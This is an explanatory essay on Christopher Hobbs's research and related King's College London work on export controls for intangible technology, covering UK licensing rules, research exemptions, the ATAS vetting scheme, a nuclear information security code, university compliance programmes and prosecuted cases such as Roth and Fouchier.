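# Christopher Hobbs on strategic trade controls and intangible technology transfer

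## Who Christopher Hobbs is, and how export controls apply to knowledge

Christopher Hobbs is Professor of Science and International Security at King's College London. He works mainly on nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material, sites and information against theft, sabotage and misuse. Some of that work touches on strategic trade controls, also called export controls. These laws require a government licence before certain military or dual-use goods, software or technology go abroad. Dual-use items have both civilian and military or weapons uses. The laws also cover intangible technology transfer, which means passing on controlled software or knowledge without a physical object, for example by email, download, teaching or conversation.

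Hobbs trained as a physicist, with a first degree from Oxford and a doctorate from the University of London, according to King's College London's *Professor Christopher Hobbs*. He has been at King's since February 2006 and is a former co-director of its Centre for Science and Security Studies. He led the UK's Nuclear Security Culture Programme from 2014 to 2022 and is now a director of the Nuclear Security Capacity Building Programme. King's won a four-year, £3.3 million government contract for the latter in July 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Nuclear Security Capacity Building* (2024). His research is largely about the people inside security systems. King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security* describes studies of why security slips at nuclear sites, how customs officials judge alarms from radiation detectors, and how relations between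 inspectors and hosts affect checks on the dismantling of warheads. The most recent of the selected publications on his profile is a September 2025 article on counterfeit parts in the nuclear supply chain. The list also includes one paper on artificial intelligence and counterfeiting, from April 2025, but none on export controls for AI models.

Christopher Hobbs's writing on intangible technology transfer includes a 2014 article on sensitive nuclear knowledge and a 2022 handbook for universities and research institutes. *New report analyses nuclear security in academic and research settings*, from King's College London, names him as one of the handbook's eight authors. A search for King's and intangible transfers mostly turns up work by other people. Ian Stewart wrote *Examining intangible controls* (2016), with contributions from Dominic Williams and Nick Gillard. It came out of a trade-control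 project at the Centre for Science and Security Studies that, according to *Project Alpha* (2022), began in 2011 and closed when Stewart left in early 2020. Emma Scott, Ross Peel, Felix Ruechardt and Nick Mitchell wrote the *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers from Universities and Research Institutes* (2020).

### From the control list to the licence

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to other states and to terrorists. It covers export controls and transfers within a country, and Stewart reads it as extending to intangible transfers. Four groups of supplier states, known as the export control regimes, largely determine what is controlled: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Wassenaar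 Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. National governments then write these controls into law and issue the licences.

The first step is to look for the item on the control list. The UK government's *Consolidated list of strategic military and dual-use items that require export authorisation* combines seven lists. Its main dual-use part has ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials, facilities and equipment) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion), and entries commonly set a technical threshold. The University of Liverpool advises its researchers that technology that does not reach the threshold is not controlled. The UK government's *UK strategic export controls* states explicitly that exporters are responsible for checking.

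Export control law applies a further test to knowledge. It defines "technology" as the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a blueprint, formula, model or manual, and "required" covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching or exceeding the performance level at which the control begins. The UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) illustrates this with an electronic converter that works across an extended temperature range, from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. The production method needs no export licence if the maker also uses it for converters with a narrower range, but a method unique to the extended-range version does need one, even if someone later uses it to make an uncontrolled product. The test does not apply to nuclear technology, where everything directly associated with the nuclear goods in category 0 is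 controlled.

An item that is not on the control list can still need a licence. Under an end-use control, the exporter must apply for one if the government has told them, or if they know or suspect, that the recipient wants the software or technology for WMD purposes. "Technology" has a very broad meaning here, and the control also covers transfers within Britain if the WMD-related use would be abroad. Other end-use controls cover certain arms embargoes and unauthorised military exports.

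Whether a transfer counts as an export depends on where the recipient is. Emailing a controlled drawing to a colleague abroad is an export, and so is reading it out to them on a video call or describing it closely enough to have the same effect. An employee who opens the company's controlled file in a hotel room in another country needs a licence, even if they don't intend to show it to anyone. The location of the server is irrelevant, and encrypting the file does not remove the need for a licence.

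Nationality is also irrelevant in Britain. A professor in London may explain a controlled process to a foreign student in the same room without a licence, provided there is no WMD end-use. Under the American "deemed export" rule, by contrast, releasing controlled information to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. Stewart gives the example of a Brazilian visitor touring an American factory that makes controlled items.

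If a licence is necessary, the exporter first looks for an open general licence, a standing permission for transfers of a defined kind. If none covers the transfer, the exporter applies for an individual licence from the Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade. A standard individual licence usually lasts two years and an open individual licence five. A company with a technology licence has to keep records, and inspectors expect to see what it sent, to whom, who sent it and when. When the licence runs out, the company must also cut off access from abroad to technology that it has, in a sense, already exported, a duty with no real counterpart for goods.

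Breaking the rules is a criminal offence. The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* lists the possible consequences as loss of licences, seizure of items, a fine, and up to ten years in prison.

Know-how for making carbon fibre is an example of how these steps combine. Scott and colleagues point out that the same production technology can be used to make sports equipment, missile components, and machinery for producing weapons-grade nuclear material. That machinery is typically the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed and may have a carbon-fibre rotor.

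Suppose a foreign maker of tennis rackets asks a British laboratory for help with its production line. If the laboratory's fibre falls below the thresholds on the control list, the list does not restrict the help the laboratory can give. If the fibre is above them, the laboratory can still share furnace settings common to ordinary grades without a licence, but it needs one to share a treatment step that alone gives the fibre its listed performance, even though the customer makes rackets. If the laboratory comes to suspect that the customer is really supplying a centrifuge programme for weapons, it needs a licence even for the ordinary furnace settings.

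### What the exemptions cover

Two exemptions matter most to researchers. The first covers basic scientific research, which the law defines as experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The UK government's guidance for academics is stricter, requiring that the work be done *solely* to add to human knowledge, with no specific short-term practical aim and no specific technical problem to solve. A materials project with an industrial partner might therefore meet the legal definition but not the one in the guidance.

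Under the guidance, work is more likely to qualify if its only intended output is a peer-reviewed article, or if it is at levels 1 to 3 of the technology readiness scale, a nine-step measure of maturity that runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. Military technology never qualifies, because by definition it has a specific application. Doctoral research in a controlled field often doesn't qualify either, because much of it is applied.

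The other exemption is for information in the public domain, meaning information available with no restriction on passing it on except copyright. This exempts most undergraduate teaching. It does not cover material behind a password, material from a supplier who decides who may have it, or research that is only intended for publication. WorldECR (2024), a trade-control journal, reported a clarification that August that sending controlled research abroad for peer review requires a licence until the research is published. Publication itself is generally not a controlled act, as the law firm Fieldfisher's *Updated UK guidance on export controls* explains. A scientist may therefore need a licence to send a paper to a foreign reviewer but not to publish it. However, Imperial College London warns its staff that putting controlled technology into the public domain to circumvent the controls might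 itself be a crime.

According to the University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control*, the WMD end-use controls take priority over both exemptions when an activity is likely to fall under those controls. A researcher therefore cannot dismiss a worrying fact about a partner on the grounds that the work is basic research.

These rules leave room for judgement. *Examining intangible controls Part 2* (Stewart, 2016), for example, reviewed a set of civil nuclear research projects between Britain and India. British officials scrutinised the projects and found that none needed a licence, since nearly all were too generic to count as specific to controlled equipment. Stewart thought that every project to which he could assign a readiness level should have been controlled, partly so that international nuclear inspectors would know about it. He and the officials disagreed over where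 research becomes "required" technology, which the definition does not settle.

### Why knowledge is harder to control than goods

Customs officers can inspect physical goods, and shipments leave a trail, but a controlled file sent electronically passes no customs post. The sender also keeps the original and can easily make more copies. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the lack of a clear physical footprint makes unauthorised transfers harder to prevent and harder to prove afterwards. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on companies and researchers who know the rules and police themselves. The sender has to recognise that the file contains controlled technology and that the recipient is abroad, and often nobody else is in a position to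 notice.

Bromley and Maletta also caution against attributing every difficulty to the technology's intangible form. Deciding whether a manual contains information necessary to produce a listed item is just as hard when the manual is on paper. Export controls govern deliberate transfers by people who lawfully hold the technology, so they do not prevent hackers from stealing it. For this reason, Stewart argued that states should require basic information security from any firm that stores controlled technology electronically, whether or not the firm exports.

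Such copying has limits because much of what a manufacturer knows is not in any file. Stewart distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, the skill they gain through practice and working alongside those who already have it. In a study published in 2015, he looked at China's effort to make its own carbon fibre, a priority in its 2011 five-year plan. Chinese firms had legitimately bought equipment overseas, acquired foreign companies and hired outside experts, but they had still not mastered making anything beyond the most common industrial grades in more than batch quantities. Industry experts told him that the hard part was bringing all the elements together, which took repeated rounds of improvement and allowed no shortcuts.

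That finding is more than a decade old and does not describe Chinese production today, but it fits Bromley and Maletta's conclusions about how capability spreads. They found that in past cases of weapons proliferation, technical data often had limited effect without knowledge and hands-on assistance, and that both often had even less effect without controlled physical goods. For carbon fibre, the laboratory's visiting engineer may therefore matter more than the technical data in its emails, though Bromley and Maletta add that it is difficult to isolate the contribution of any one element.

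### Vetting people

If skill travels in people's heads, a government that wants to control it has to pay attention to the people. British export law mostly doesn't do this, because a conversation entirely inside the country is normally not an export. The UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* covers part of that gap by requiring certain foreign students and researchers to get a certificate from the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office before they start work in sensitive fields. For several kinds of visa, they need the certificate before they can apply. The scheme covers relevant master's courses, doctorates and research jobs, along with some undergraduate degrees that include a master's year.

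Applicants give details of their previous studies, employment, publications and funding, and name two referees. A decision takes at least 30 working days, and refused applicants must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same course or research at the same institution. A student who changes supervisor needs a new certificate.

The scheme has changed since Stewart described it in 2016, when it applied to postgraduate students and exempted nationals of the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It has also covered researchers since 21 May 2021, according to the University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, and now applies to advanced conventional military technology as well as WMD. The list of exempt countries has grown to 38 and includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

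ATAS applies according to a person's nationality, while export licensing depends on location, and each system misses people whom the other might catch. An Iranian doctoral student needs a certificate to join a British materials laboratory, but no one needs an export licence to teach that student there. An American colleague needs no certificate. If either of them, or their British supervisor, takes controlled data to another country on a laptop, that is an export, and the controls again depend on the traveller realising it.

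## How sensitive nuclear knowledge leaks, and the case for self-governance

A law that works only if travellers remember what is on their laptops depends heavily on their habits. Wyn Bowen, a professor of non-proliferation at King's, and Hobbs argued in *Sensitive Nuclear Information* (2014) for working on such habits directly. Sensitive nuclear information is information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon, steal nuclear material or attack a nuclear site. Bowen and Hobbs were concerned with terrorists and other non-state groups rather than with governments seeking a bomb.

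In the abstract of *Sensitive Nuclear Information*, Bowen and Hobbs argue that such information is hard to protect because it is so diverse, different communities hold it, and it can pass between people in many ways. They see limits to what international instruments and national laws can achieve, and conclude that bottom-up initiatives that encourage people to govern themselves responsibly deserve development and support.

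The abstract contains no examples, but other documents do. According to the UK Government's *Working together for better information security in nuclear technology* (2013), British officials wanted to protect details of how nuclear material is stored and transported, along with research that could help someone assemble a bomb. Daniel Salisbury adds the layout of facilities in *1540*, a set of slides on codes of conduct from King's. A delivery timetable may be useful to a thief for a week, while a weapon design may be useful for decades, and the haulier who has the timetable will probably never see the design.

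Nuclear Universities' *Nuclear Information Security*, a page for British nuclear academics, describes the risk that people in universities and research institutes will pass on sensitive knowledge unwittingly. Knowledge can also leak through commercial research, as in a Norwegian case that Stewart describes. In 2010 the body that runs the Brazilian navy's nuclear programme asked Norway's Institute for Energy Technology to help develop fuel pellets, and they signed a contract a year later. The institute reportedly made a fuel sample to Brazilian specifications, tested it in its research reactor at Halden using 20.2 grams of uranium, and sent the results to Brazil electronically. The Norwegian government had not authorised the work, and Stewart understood in 2016 that a police investigation was still under way. The institute regularly sold such tests to foreign clients, so the transfer would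 have looked like ordinary business.

These examples also show the limits of export control law. A plan of the guard posts at a reactor site could help a saboteur, but it is not "technology" in the export control sense, so other laws have to protect it. Even for weapons technology, the control lists had surprising gaps. Stewart found that the international regimes' lists did not expressly include designs for nuclear weapons or technology for the stainless steel fuel cladding typical of submarine reactors.

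### The summit statement and the King's code

Self-governance had official backing before the article appeared. At the Nuclear Security Summit in Seoul in March 2012, one of a series of leaders' meetings on nuclear terrorism, Britain led a statement on information security that 31 states joined. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit, Seoul, March 2012* (2012) gives the full text, which commits the signatories to some or all of 13 actions, as appropriate to their national contexts. (Nuclear Universities counts 12.) One is to encourage ethical codes or other self-governance pledges among nuclear scientists and academics, including those in dual-use fields. More conventional actions include vetting all nuclear industry staff to a high standard and setting up government processes to monitor and control the export of nuclear knowledge from academic institutions. The signatories therefore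 saw codes as an addition to legal controls.

According to the UK Government, British officials wanted academics to write a code themselves because they expected a document that academics produced and owned to have far more credibility with its readers. Officials had also met resistance, which they put down to misconceptions about their aims. People often misunderstood the phrase "information security" to mean cyber security.

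King's drafted the code in partnership with the Foreign Office. According to the United Nations' *Information Note*, an unofficial summary of a later event, the Institute of Physics, the professional body for physicists, also helped with the drafting. Neither account names individual authors. The draft gave basic guidance on building a strong culture of nuclear information security. It was meant to encourage people to exchange knowledge while making them more aware of the risks.

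In 2013 research fellows, established academics and people from industry discussed the draft code in two sessions and were lukewarm about it. They agreed that British nuclear researchers already fully understood the need to protect sensitive findings, and that the code was too high-level to be useful to them. They thought other groups of researchers needed a code more. They also disliked the name, because "code of conduct" suggested bureaucracy or legal obligations. They asked instead for updated guidance on export control law, and for experts from government and non-governmental organisations to contribute to university ethics and induction courses.

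This verdict deserves some caution because the participants were judging their own community, and people who attend a session on nuclear information security are probably not those most likely to disclose something by accident. Their request for export control guidance is harder to dismiss. A researcher can accept the general need for care and still not know whether a particular dataset requires a licence, and a statement of principles will not answer that question. Salisbury likewise argued that codes need practical guidance and someone to manage and implement them.

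Participants also expected British institutions to adopt the code only if a body such as the Royal Academy of Engineering endorsed it. As an alternative, they suggested that research funders ask grant applicants about possible dual-use issues and how they manage them. This might have worked better than the code, since a code is easier to ignore than a question on a grant form.

### What became of the code

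King's and the Foreign Office planned to develop the draft for an international audience, finish the text in January 2014 and present it before the third summit, in The Hague that March. It is unclear whether they did. Britain presented work on the code to an international working group in October 2013, according to the Arms Control Association (2014). *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2015) reviews what states had done about information security but does not mention the code. Neither does the British government's report to the 2016 summit, nor King's College London's account of its own impact on nuclear security between 2014 and 2020. Some institutions may still have used the code, but if it had been widely adopted, at least one of these three documents would probably have mentioned it.

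States had more to report about rules for government and industry. The version of the statement issued in The Hague had 35 signatories, and 21 countries and the European Union submitted progress reports. Cann and colleagues describe how Canada and the Czech Republic were establishing national standards for protecting electronic data, the United Arab Emirates had a new manual for managing sensitive information, and the United States had created cyber security regulations for the nuclear industry. There was some work on awareness too. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London held an expert workshop with King's and the British and Dutch governments, which the signatories cited in their 2014 statement.

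The Arms Control Association found more progress on the 2012 summit statements that had specific action items than on those with only vague commitments. A pledge to encourage other people to write ethical codes is very vague. Governments could also regulate nuclear operators directly, whereas a code for academics needed a professional body to adopt it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes and advises states on nuclear security, published its own guidance in February 2015 as No. 23-G in its Nuclear Security Series. The UK Government's *National Progress Report* (2016) describes it as the first IAEA guidance on nuclear information security, and says the agency thereby recognised information security measures as an essential part of a state's nuclear security regime. British officials claimed to have inspired the guidance, although the signatories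 in Seoul were already expecting improved IAEA guidance on the subject. Like the code, the guidance is advice, but governments can write it into national rules that bind nuclear operators.

The code appeared in public once more, on 6 November 2014, when King's hosted a day on intangible transfers and academic freedom for the UN Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540. Bowen presented it in a session on "bottom up approaches", alongside Catriona McLeish of the Harvard Sussex Programme, who spoke about biology. According to the United Nations summary, McLeish said that codes of conduct were more the norm than the exception in biology, because governments had failed to develop a way of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear research already has inspectors and long-established supplier rules, which may be one reason why a code seemed less necessary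 to nuclear researchers.

Rosemary Boyle of Cambridge University said that researchers might not know about the proliferation risks of their work, and that even those who did wanted it published. This difficulty applies to both fields. Better information helps researchers recognize the risks, but it does much less to reduce their wish to publish, because academic careers depend on publishing.

### Stewart's case for more law

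In his 2016 report, Stewart concluded that controls on intangible technology play an important part in non-proliferation, but that the export controls then in place were poorly suited to the job. Like Bowen and Hobbs, he thought existing law was not enough. He also wanted governments to work with companies and universities on practical guidance, much as the academics had asked in 2013.

Most of his other remedies, however, were new legal powers. He proposed penalties for people who wilfully or negligently put controlled information into the public domain, and a ban on citizens helping WMD programmes anywhere in the world. He suggested that states might make it a crime to possess a nuclear weapon design, as some already do with information useful to terrorists. He also outlined a scheme in which the most sensitive WMD-related material would lose the exemption for public information. He looked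 to Resolution 1540 for international coordination because it applies to all states.

Stewart wanted a clearer limit to the exemption for basic science. He favoured ending it at about level 4 or 5 of the technology readiness scale, where researchers start validating a technology in the laboratory or in realistic conditions, with perhaps a lower threshold for single-use technologies such as nuclear weapons. He did not apply this limit consistently, because in his review of British and Indian nuclear projects he would have controlled work that he placed at level 3. Readiness levels are more familiar to researchers than the legal definition, but someone still has to judge which level a project has reached.

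One clear advantage of licensing over a code is that it leaves a record. If the Norwegian institute had applied for a licence, the government could have blocked the transfer or attached conditions to it. Norway would also have passed the details to the IAEA, whose inspectors could have compared them with Brazil's declarations. Stewart considered this reporting important even when a government would have approved the transfer. A conscientious scientist who follows a code and decides that a project is harmless leaves no such record, so nobody can check the decision.

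The two works also differ in the threat they address. Stewart was mostly concerned with states trying to build up a capability, which need tacit knowledge as well as documents, so a leaked document is only a starting point. He found that this holds even for 3D printing, where a digital file contains the whole design but someone needs practical skill to create it and set up the machine. Bowen and Hobbs were concerned with terrorism. An attacker can read a floor plan or a delivery schedule without special training, so the leaked document may be most of what the attacker lacks, and the need for tacit knowledge offers little protection.

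Stewart's ideas on data security bring self-governance closest to law. He suggested that governments could extend the payment card industry's security standard to companies that hold controlled technology. The standard's requirements include encrypting card data sent over open networks, restricting access to people with a business need, and tracking who uses the data. Although it is an industry standard, every firm that handles card payments must comply with it. A profession's own rules can evidently have force if compliance is a condition of doing business, and a question on a grant form would have worked similarly.

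### People who mean to leak

Voluntary restraint depends on people who would rather not do harm. In 2011 the analyst Dallas Boyd argued for it as an alternative to censorship. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) discussed Boyd's paper in *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*. Boyd wanted scientists, journalists and others to hold back sensitive details out of civic duty, and those who spread them recklessly to face public disapproval. Boyd conceded that perhaps the greatest obstacle was the unresolved question of how harmful such information is. FAS added that the people most receptive to this appeal had probably accepted it already. The 2013 discussion of the King's code fits that objection, since the researchers who attended said they already agreed with the code's aims.

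Disapproval is unlikely to deter someone who intends to leak, since an employee who sells reactor plans will do it secretly and one who publishes them out of conviction may welcome the attention. The signatories in Seoul had other measures in mind for such people, including staff vetting and training to reduce the threat from insiders. A code also does little about a student who hides an intention to misuse the knowledge or forms one later. One of Stewart's cases is the scientist known as "Dr Germ", who studied in Britain before returning to Iraq to work on its biological weapons programme. Her teachers could have followed a code and still taught her.

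The law also has limits, because a prosecution usually comes after the information is out. Stewart accepted that it is very hard to stop public information from spreading, although it can sometimes be removed from the internet or hidden. He also acknowledged that controls on open publication raise free speech questions. Still, a criminal penalty may deter some people whom a code would not. His proposed offence would cover negligence as well as intent. That would make good guidance more important, because it is hard to call researchers negligent if nobody has explained the rules to them.

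## How universities and research institutes apply export controls

Explaining the rules falls largely to the organisations that employ the researchers. *Nuclear Security within Academic and Research Organisations* (Chung, Dewey and colleagues, 2022) looks at how six of them handle it: the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and Purdue University in the United States, the South African Nuclear Energy Corporation, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv, and King's. In 2020 and 2021 Hobbs and his co-authors held semi-structured interviews with academic and professional staff about how security had developed, what had caused trouble and what had worked. The British government paid for the handbook through Hobbs's Nuclear Security Culture Programme.

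Much of the handbook is about guards, locks and radioactive sources, and export controls come up mainly in the Georgia Tech, Purdue and Ukrainian chapters. The main tool in those chapters is the internal compliance programme, which sets out an organisation's own procedures for spotting controlled work, screening partners and obtaining licences. A full programme also has visible backing from senior management, staff with clear responsibility for it, training and regular audits. Ukraine requires a government-approved programme only from organisations that trade in military goods or want a general or open licence. Other organisations can adopt whichever parts they find useful.

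### A research project at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech has done classified work for decades, and it reviews every sponsored research project. When researchers submit a proposal, they fill in a checklist covering export controls, intellectual property, nuclear and radiological materials, and research on human subjects. If the project wins funding, they answer the same questions again, which lets the university catch anything that changed during negotiations with the sponsor. If any answer raises concern, they go to the export control team in the Office of Research Integrity Assurance.

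The team first checks whether the project counts as fundamental research, the American counterpart of Britain's exemption for basic science. The American exemption is broader in one way. GAO's *Export Controls* (2020), an audit for the US Congress, explains that it can also cover applied research, as long as researchers ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on them for commercial or security reasons. A clause that lets the sponsor block publication can therefore turn an exempt project into a controlled one.

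The office also checks outside partners against the government's lists of denied parties and looks for links to foreign militaries. If a partner is on a list, the project stops. For controlled work, the university draws up a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the data, how they may use it and where they must store it. Every member signs the plan before joining the project. Each year, staff review the arrangements for sharing information with partners.

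The export control team contacts each new researcher individually and runs a two-hour course twice a month that uses real prosecutions as examples. More unusually, six researchers serve as export control coordinators, with half their time paid for reviewing projects and talking to colleagues about the rules. Chung and colleagues call the role vital because a compliance officer may know the control list well and still not see what a new technique could do. However, six half-time posts amount to three full-time salaries, which a smaller university might struggle to fund.

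### Purdue and Kyiv

Purdue, in rural Indiana, formalised its export control programme in 2005, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the growth of its international work. An eight-person office checks every proposal for restrictions on publication or on participants' citizenship. As at Georgia Tech, controlled projects need a technology control plan. At Purdue, the project's staff, the head of department and the head of IT all sign it. When the university checks partners, it also uses lists from other countries, such as Australia and Japan. If a partner's name appears on a list, staff find out why and discuss the risk with the researcher.

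Purdue exercises less control over results. It has no central committee for sensitive findings, so academics police themselves and their research students. People who write about reactor security leave out details such as the number and position of cameras, and sometimes the university's name.

Purdue's staff have noticed that a department sends them more questions after they visit it. This observation is informal, but it is one of the few signs in the handbook that outreach changes what researchers do. The university also surveyed people who work with radiological materials, and then sent a wider survey on nuclear security to about 30,000 students and staff. Even many of those who handled the materials had a limited understanding of security. Respondents generally believed that a threat existed but did not necessarily know how to prevent or respond to it.

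The Kyiv institute belongs to Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, which had 28,500 staff and about 180 institutes and other research facilities. Four specialists and an administrator at the institute answered export control questions for the whole academy. They also prepared licence applications and compiled a dossier on each long-term visitor. The national security services used these dossiers to decide whom to admit. The specialists had to fit this work around their own research, because funding rules did not let them make export control their main job.

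A compliance team once spotted a plan to hire two postdoctoral researchers from Iran for nuclear-related work while Iran was under international sanctions. Chung and colleagues say the appointments would have violated export controls. This is the only case in the handbook of a compliance team stopping a specific transfer of knowledge.

The academy's system had large gaps. The academy did not train all its researchers in what not to disclose when travelling, and it did not examine foreign partner institutions in detail. Visiting scientists could not enter every building, but they could talk freely to anyone. After Russia annexed Crimea, dual-use exports to Russia required licences, yet many researchers were unaware of the change and some resisted ending old collaborations. The specialists wanted a full compliance programme for the academy, but they expected scientists to reject one that relied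 on formal procedures. This chapter was finished in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the war may have made those plans out of date.

### Checking papers before they appear

In South Korea, government officials must approve the contents of a paper on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, before researchers present it at an international conference. Officials also review the recruitment of foreign nationals to fuel-cycle projects. If they find strategic information, the researchers need an export licence. This goes well beyond British practice and creates the kind of official record that Stewart wanted. Chung and colleagues do not report how often officials object or how long they take, so it is hard to judge how much the reviews burden researchers.

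Radiation protection staff at King's may review laboratory reports and articles before publication and remove details that would reveal where the university keeps radioactive sources or what devices it uses. They try to preserve as much of the research value as possible, which is usually easy because details such as room numbers add little to a medical physics paper.

The handbook advises other institutions that lack an export control system not to introduce everything at once, because that would overburden staff. They can start with public commitment from their leaders, awareness-raising, and enough trained advisers, and add further measures later. Chung and colleagues also recommend hiring people with research experience for compliance teams and giving academics a chance to shape new controls. They warn against treating data as a lesser risk than radioactive material, a mistake they say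 people sometimes make.

Another suggestion is to tell staff about past incidents, with the names removed. The South African corporation does this, and its procedures require a senior manager to include any leak of sensitive information in a quarterly presentation. But an organisation can only pass on lessons from incidents it hears about, and some of the corporation's employees had not reported incidents because they did not want to be drawn into an investigation. There were also doubts about how anonymous a report from a small team could be.

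### When the controls fail

In 2020, Scott and other colleagues of Hobbs's at King's catalogued 14 cases in which things went wrong or nearly did. Seven are about institutions, including Georgia Tech, and seven are about individual researchers.

In 2009 an instructor about to retire from Georgia Tech recorded a course on infrared technology for weapon-aiming systems. The course was restricted under State Department regulations. He asked the university's media staff to copy the video to a DVD for his successor, but they had technical trouble and offered to put the material online instead. He agreed, thinking that only people inside Georgia Tech would have access, but the files were open to anyone. By the time he noticed, 15 days later, users in 36 countries had viewed them 676 times. Sixteen of those views were of the video, all from the United States. The other 660 were of the slides, and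 some came from China, Pakistan and Iran. Fourteen of the slides showed technical data from export-controlled sources.

Georgia Tech took nearly six months to notify the State Department. It then reported that an army official had said many of the slides had since received approval for public release. The army denied this, and the university withdrew the statement. The State Department found serious violations. Georgia Tech gave staff more training and began requiring written approval for recordings of restricted courses.

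Chung and colleagues call Georgia Tech a leading example for other institutions and do not mention this release, although Emma Scott and Ross Peel worked on both publications. The later reforms may justify the praise. The case still shows a limit of the system described in the handbook, which follows research projects from proposal onwards. The instructor's course was not a research proposal, and someone in media support uploaded it. The media support supervisor later said he had completely forgotten about the restrictions. Scott and colleagues suggest that putting the word "restricted" in the file names might have been enough to prevent the release.

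John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma actuators, devices that control airflow with ionised air. The contract stated that export controls applied, and Roth had received warnings, but he still insisted on involving a Chinese doctoral student. Under the original plan, this student would do only basic research while an American student did the sensitive applied work. However, the two began to share results, with Roth's support.

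University officials told Roth several times not to take sensitive files to China or discuss the project there. In 2006 he took project documents on a lecture tour and, according to his agenda, spoke about the work. He also had the student email him a draft paper through a Chinese professor. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. The university reported the violations as soon as it learned of them and was not prosecuted.

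Christopher Watterson, a researcher at the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes the email in the centre's *From lecture halls to jail cells*. Poor hotel wi-fi had kept Roth from downloading the paper before a conference deadline, and five of its pages contained Air Force data. Watterson writes that Roth went to prison "simply for emailing" the draft. This wording makes the case sound more alarming to ordinary academics than it should. Prosecutors brought 15 counts of unlicensed export, along with conspiracy and fraud charges, and the student's access to the project was a central part of the case.

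In *Trade, Technology, and the Ivory Tower* (2026), Watterson and Ana Sánchez Cobaleda list seven ways in which controlled technology can illegally leave a university: publications, teaching, sales, research partnerships, employment, diversion and theft. The Georgia Tech release counts as teaching, and Roth's case as both employment and a prospective publication. The catalogue also includes a sale by the University of Massachusetts Lowell, which in 2007 sent atmospheric testing equipment worth about $190,000 to Pakistan's space agency. The equipment was not on the American control list, but the agency was on a list of restricted buyers, so the university needed a licence, which it would probably have got. Checking the buyer's name against that list would have prevented the violation.

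A compliance office is less able to stop diversion and theft. Wentong Cai, a graduate student at Iowa State University, used his university email address and letterhead to seek military-grade sensors. He said they were for laboratory work, but his cousin intended to smuggle them to China. The supplier was an undercover agent. Yu Long, an engineer at an American defence company's research centre, completed the required export control training and signed the company's undertakings, but still took a company hard drive full of controlled documents to China. Scott and colleagues conclude from Long's case that compliance programmes need ways to detect breaches as well as rules for staff to follow.

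### How strong the evidence is

The handbook is a good guide to what compliance staff do, but it offers little evidence of how much they prevent. The Ukrainian chapter relies on interviews with the head and deputy head of the group it describes. In the King's chapter, the authors assess their own employer. The South African chapter credits the British programme behind the handbook with helping the corporation to integrate safety and security. These interviewees and authors had reasons to see the programmes favourably, though that does not make their accounts wrong. No chapter measures leaks before and after a reform, which would be difficult because a successful leak may never come to light. The catalogue has the reverse problem, because it consists of cases that officials or journalists noticed.

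The American audit is more independent. GAO visited nine universities and compared their practices with eight elements of an effective compliance programme. Seven generally met the government's guidelines, but some had gaps in risk assessment, training, internal audits or compliance manuals. GAO chose the nine from institutions with large research budgets and cautions that they cannot represent the whole sector. Following the guidelines also does not prove that a university prevents leaks.

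According to Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024), the US Commerce Department reviewed cases in which universities had admitted releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals. Most of those universities had not understood the deemed export rules, and weak internal controls and training had contributed to the releases. Tauwhare (2015) found that few of Britain's top 24 research universities had a formal export control policy.

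### Academic freedom

Many researchers object to these controls on principle. Universities depend on open inquiry, and restricting who may join a project or read its results directly interferes with it. One of the Ukrainian specialists said scientists regard whatever is in their heads as their private business. Roth reportedly argued that his university's policy against discrimination overrode export law.

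In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier and his team at Erasmus University Medical Centre in Rotterdam modified H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to submit the paper to the journal *Science*. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published in June. The medical centre then went to court for a ruling that he had never needed one.

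Fouchier argued that the work was basic research because it aimed to understand how the virus spreads and described no product. He added that all the methods were already public and that his team had merely applied them systematically. He believed researchers should decide whether their work is exempt, and the state should step in only if they get it wrong. The government replied that *Science* would not have accepted a paper with nothing new in it.

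In 2013 a district court sided with the government. It held that making the virus airborne was a practical goal and that courts must read the exemptions narrowly, because governments could not prevent proliferation if each researcher decided what was exempt. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015, ruling that Fouchier and the medical centre had no legal interest in a dispute over a licence they had already received and used. The litigation therefore left open where basic research ends. Scott and colleagues call the narrow reading a legal precedent in their summary, even though they describe the appeal in their account of the case.

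Officials can also find that line hard to draw. University representatives told GAO that US Department of Defense staff misunderstood the term "fundamental research", and the department acknowledged that some had interpreted the rules inconsistently. This weakens the case for leaving the decision entirely to governments. Fouchier's proposal is still flawed, though, because a researcher's mistake may become apparent only after publication, when a licence is no use.

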